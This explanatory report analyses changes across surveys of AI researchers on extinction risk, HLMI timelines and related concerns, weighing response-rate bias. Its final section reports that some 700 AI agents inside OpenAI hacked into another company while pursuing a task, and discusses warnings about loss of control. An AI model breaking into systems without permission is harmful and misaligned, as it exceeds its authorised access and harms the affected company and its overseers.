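Small changes since 2023 are much more doubtful, because the response rate fell by a third. For example, the share who said "much slower" progress would make them most optimistic rose from 5% to 9% in 2024. If everyone with this opinion had kept answering while others stopped, their share would have risen from 5% to 7.5% even if nobody had changed their mind.

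The apparent rise in fear of extinction has the same weakness. Across the three wordings, about 47% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Chance alone would rarely produce that increase in samples of this size, but a change of about five points in the gap between respondents' and non-respondents' views could. The fall in concern about false information, from 86% to 83%, is too small to interpret.

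The evidence that researchers have come to expect HLMI sooner since 2016 is stronger. The change between 2022 and 2023 was large and statistically significant, and respondents in the next wave, drawn from the same six venues, gave still earlier dates. But for 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 questionnaire, respondents in the later waves gave later dates than those in 2016.

The growing shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies could also affect the trend. In 2023, industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, but "industry" includes many companies that do not build the most advanced systems. If staff at the leading companies expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, as some of their public statements suggest, the later surveys may understate how much expectations have changed.

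### Events since the last answers

The 2024 respondents answered before some of the events that now dominate discussion of AI risk. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in summer 2026 while trying to solve a problem. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

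These warnings come from people who work on AI safety, so they do not show what the wider field now thinks. The incident could matter more for the answers about power-seeking, which at least half of respondents in 2023 thought unlikely by 2043. Some might now change their answer because agents broke into a system without permission, though others would say that the agents were pursuing a task and had no interest in power. The answers given after ChatGPT arrived showed that a dramatic event need not change researchers' views on every premise.
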